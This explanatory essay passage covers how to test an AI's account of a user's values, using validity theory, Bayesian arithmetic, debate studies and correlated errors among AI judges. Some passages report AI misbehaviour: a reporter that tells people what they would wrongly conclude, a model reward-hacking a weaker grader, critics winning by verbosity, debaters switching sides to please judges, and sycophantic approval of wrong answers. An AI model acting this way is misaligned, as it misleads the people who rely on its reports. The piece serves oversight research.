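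In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition, and other findings can help decide which. If fraternity brothers rate high scorers as tenser, that supports the anxiety explanation. If the scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

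A tester could treat the independence account of Ana the same way. It predicts that she will choose solo work even under her manager, and perhaps that she hates borrowing money and would rather drive herself than share a lift. It also implies that details such as the time of day an offer arrives should make little difference. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to varied predictions like these than to many similar ones, because a rival account is unlikely to predict them all correctly too.

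A prediction may fail because the account is wrong, because the theory behind the prediction is wrong (people who prize independence might happily borrow money), or because the test was badly designed. The tester may then revise the theory, but has to check the new version on new data. Otherwise the assistant could explain away every failure, for example by saying that Ana accepted a lift only because it was raining. Even after many successful predictions, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated" to be correct.

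Cronbach and Meehl also describe an early problem with held-out prediction. Many studies had measured a judge's empathy by how well the judge predicted a stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see everybody, so they were not evidence of insight into that stranger. Digital twins that score well by giving typical answers raise the same problem.

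### Several values, several methods

Two measures of a value can agree because both rely on the same flawed method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore recommends measuring several traits, each by several methods. In the 1934 data on schoolchildren that it uses as an example, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than either trait.

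The table applies their method to value models, using invented correlations for 200 people. Each person gets two scores for how much they value independence and two for how much they value rest. In each pair, one score comes from an AI's written profile of the person and the other from the person's choices on separating questions.

| | Independence (profile) | Rest (profile) | Independence (choices) |
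|---|---|---|---|
| Rest (profile) | 0.60 | | |
| Independence (choices) | 0.45 | 0.20 | |
| Rest (choices) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske first ask whether different methods agree about the same trait. Here they do, with correlations of 0.45 for independence and 0.25 for rest. These should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.20 and 0.15. The correlation for independence is well above both, but the one for rest is only slightly above 0.20.

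The profile fails the next test, which is that two methods' scores for the same trait should correlate more strongly than one method's scores for two different traits. The profile's scores for independence and rest correlate at 0.60, although people's choices suggest that the two values are largely unrelated. Perhaps the AI gives high scores on both to anyone who often says no. A fourth test, which needs at least three traits, is whether the pattern of correlations between traits is the same for each method.

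A test can also fail to measure anything distinct from what other tests measure. In a 1936 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated just as strongly, at 0.29 to 0.40, with different kinds of questions from a test of general mental alertness. A test of "values independence" could likewise measure little more than a tendency to turn things down.

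Campbell and Fiske note that two methods can be more or less independent. Ana's approval of a profile she has just read is hardly a separate method, but a list of reasons she wrote before reading it is much closer to one.

### What three tests add up to

Bayes' rule shows how much several tests can establish together. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before any test, the assistant's account of Ana has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Each test the account passes multiplies the odds by the share of true accounts that pass that test, divided by the share of fluent false accounts that pass it.

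| Test passed | True accounts that pass | Fluent false accounts that pass | Ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
| It predicts her choices | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 32% |
| It predicts her answers to separating questions | 70% | 10% | 7 | 77% |

If the tests are independent, the final odds are 1/4 × 1.33 × 1.4 × 7, or about 3.3 to 1. The separating questions raise the odds most because few false accounts pass them. Even if Ana approved of every true account, her approval would multiply the odds by only 1.67, because she would still approve of 60% of the false ones. It would take seven independent tests as weak as her approval to match the separating questions. If the account passed the first two tests but failed the separating questions, the probability that it is true would fall to about 13%.

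The first two tests probably aren't independent. An account built on common assumptions about why people refuse work may both sound right to Ana and predict most of her refusals. If the tests were independent, 60% × 50% = 30% of false accounts would pass both. If every false account that predicted well also won her approval, 50% would. In either case, 80% × 70% = 56% of true accounts would pass both. Passing both would therefore be almost no evidence in the second case, because the combined ratio would fall from 1.87 to 1.12. The final probability would fall from 77% to 66%.

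A shared error in the separating questions would lower the final probability more. Suppose the assistant wrote the questions and unintentionally chose ones that favored its account, so that 40% of false accounts passed instead of 10%. The final probability would be only 45%, even if the other two tests were independent.

Nobody has published such pass rates for accounts of people's values, but researchers could estimate them by putting foils through the same tests. The pass rate of plausible foils matters most, because the 7 depends heavily on the 10%.

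### An AI that reports what people would believe

Ana could also ask another AI to check the account, but that AI might have learned to say what she would find convincing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each action, and people choose the actions whose predicted videos look good. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake that looks the same on camera. The AI may know about the fake, because it has to work out what will happen before it can predict the video.

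Developers could train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using easy cases in which people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts the AI's knowledge into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers only when the person would be fooled, which is when the answer matters most. If people made mistakes in the training data, training would even favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

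Informing people better only partly solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider giving people AI assistants, including ones trained through debate. The reporter could then simulate a person with all that help, and it would still be wrong wherever the AI knew something that the helped person didn't. This is a worst-case argument, and they don't claim to know which reporter ordinary training would produce.

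Suppose Ana's refusals mostly come on the days after meetings with her manager, and she hasn't noticed. A direct translator would tell her about the pattern. A human simulator trained on users' confirmations would say that she values independence, because that is what she would conclude from her own messages. Her case is harder than the diamond in one respect, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep to plain facts, while what Ana would stand by on reflection is part of what makes something her value. An AI that simulates her judgement may therefore help predict what she would endorse but still be wrong about why she refused.

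*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible remedy: telling a model during training how reliable each piece of feedback is, then asking it to answer as if a reliable judge were evaluating it. In one small experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and training partly rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. With accurate labels for how easily the evaluator could be swayed, the model approved 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% without labels. But three of the nine training runs did not improve. To use this method with Ana, a developer would have to know which of her confirmations were careless.

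### Critics and debates

A second AI could instead argue against the account. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Proponents hope that a falsehood is easier to expose than to defend.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate between AIs with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either answer, did not help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Accuracy improved most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when several people's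 votes after the debate were combined and weighted by confidence, and discussion among the judges added no further benefit.

When AI models judged, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. On code and logic problems, a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The benefit came mainly from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

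Critics may also be useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model grading its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions. Adding a critic kept the grader reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because in early trials it won almost every time by writing more.

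Debate also looks better when it is compared with an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time. Ana's assistant chooses which account to give, so a fairer comparison is with an adviser who can say what it thinks. In two studies with human judges, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for assisted checking over just consulting such an adviser.

### Do these results apply to values?

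All of these experiments used questions with known answers. So did *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), because it dealt with disputed facts. It found that debate improved accuracy by about 7% among people with strong prior beliefs.

Two other studies did concern values, but neither could measure accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models debated 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. Before some debates, the models read a description of the judge and could then choose a side. They often dropped their earlier position for the one that this judge would favour. The AI judge wasn't actually given the personality described, and it picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing. Its prior opinion seems to have mattered more than the arguments. When another model compared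 individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's earlier position as clearer, so a clear argument for the independence account wouldn't show that the AI believed it.

In the other study, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), models discussed who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they took turns, the speaking order strongly affected some of them. Such models could therefore reach agreement simply because one kept its verdict and the others changed theirs to match.

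No published experiment seems to have tested whether debate helps people identify their own values. To test this, Ana could answer questions on which two rival accounts of her values predict different answers, then seal her answers. Two AIs would argue for the rival accounts, and a friend would predict Ana's answers before and after reading the debate. If debates improved such predictions for many people, they would be helping the friends recognise better accounts. Ana herself would be a poor judge because she already knows her answers.

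In the meantime, a critic is probably most useful when it gives Ana something to check. It could find a dated message that the independence account can't explain, or propose a rival account and a question that would distinguish between the two. Its opinion about her motives deserves less weight than a message she can reread.

### Why different AIs make the same mistakes

Ana could ask several critics in case one is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about what one sentence implies about another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was no more accurate than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

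Kohli and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, both use a formula that converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

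*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found that errors in forecasting events were strongly correlated across three companies' models (0.74 to 0.82). The paper suggests that overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may explain this. All three are plausible, but nobody has shown how much each contributes. When Hossain and colleagues gave small models extra training on preferences, the models' errors became slightly less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but the frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study shared errors about as much across companies as within one.

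More capable models don't seem to solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Mixing strong and weak models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the same test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

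In Ana's case, suppose each AI endorses 90% of true accounts and 40% of fluent false ones (these numbers are also invented). If three AIs err independently and all endorse the independence account, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 11.4, taking the probability from 20% to 74%. If they always give the same verdict, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.25, as they would with one AI, and the probability rises to 36%. Models trained on the same everyday explanations of refusals could easily be closer to the second case. Disagreement between models doesn't prove that they judge independently either, since they can interpret the same written principle differently, and some reverse a verdict when told they had given the opposite one.

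### How much proof does each use need?

How sure the assistant should be depends on what it intends to do. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that people can use an inadequately validated test to find possibilities to confirm with other evidence, but not to justify "terminal decisions".

Suppose acting on a correct account gains G, acting on a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing brings neither gain nor loss. Acting is then worthwhile when the probability that the account is correct exceeds L/(L + G). The table uses invented gains and losses.

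| Use of the account | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest that Ana decline a project | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| Decline a meeting that she can easily rebook | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Turn down a job offer for good | 1 | 50 | 98% |

Ana's approval and good ordinary predictions raise the probability that the account is correct to at most 32%, which is enough for the assistant to make a suggestion. Adding the separating questions raises it to 77%, enough to decline the meeting. But if approval and prediction fully share their errors, the probability with all three tests is only 66%, just too low to decline the meeting. A second, independent set of equally good separating questions would raise the 77% to about 96%, which is still too low for the job offer.

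With a job offer, the assistant can ask Ana, which takes her a minute. The highest standard matters most when the person can't answer, as with an unconscious patient. Doctors can't always wait for 98%, because delay may also do irreversible harm. But if continuing treatment keeps both options open, it gives the family time to look for better evidence.

Suggestions carry risks too, because an account of someone's values can change those values. The assistant should therefore present a weakly supported account as a guess and mention the alternatives. Reversible actions can also add up. Ana could rebook any one meeting, but if the assistant declines 30 over a year, her colleagues may stop inviting her. And she can reverse only what she knows about, so an assistant that filters out job advertisements without telling her needs stronger evidence than one that moves them to a folder she can open.
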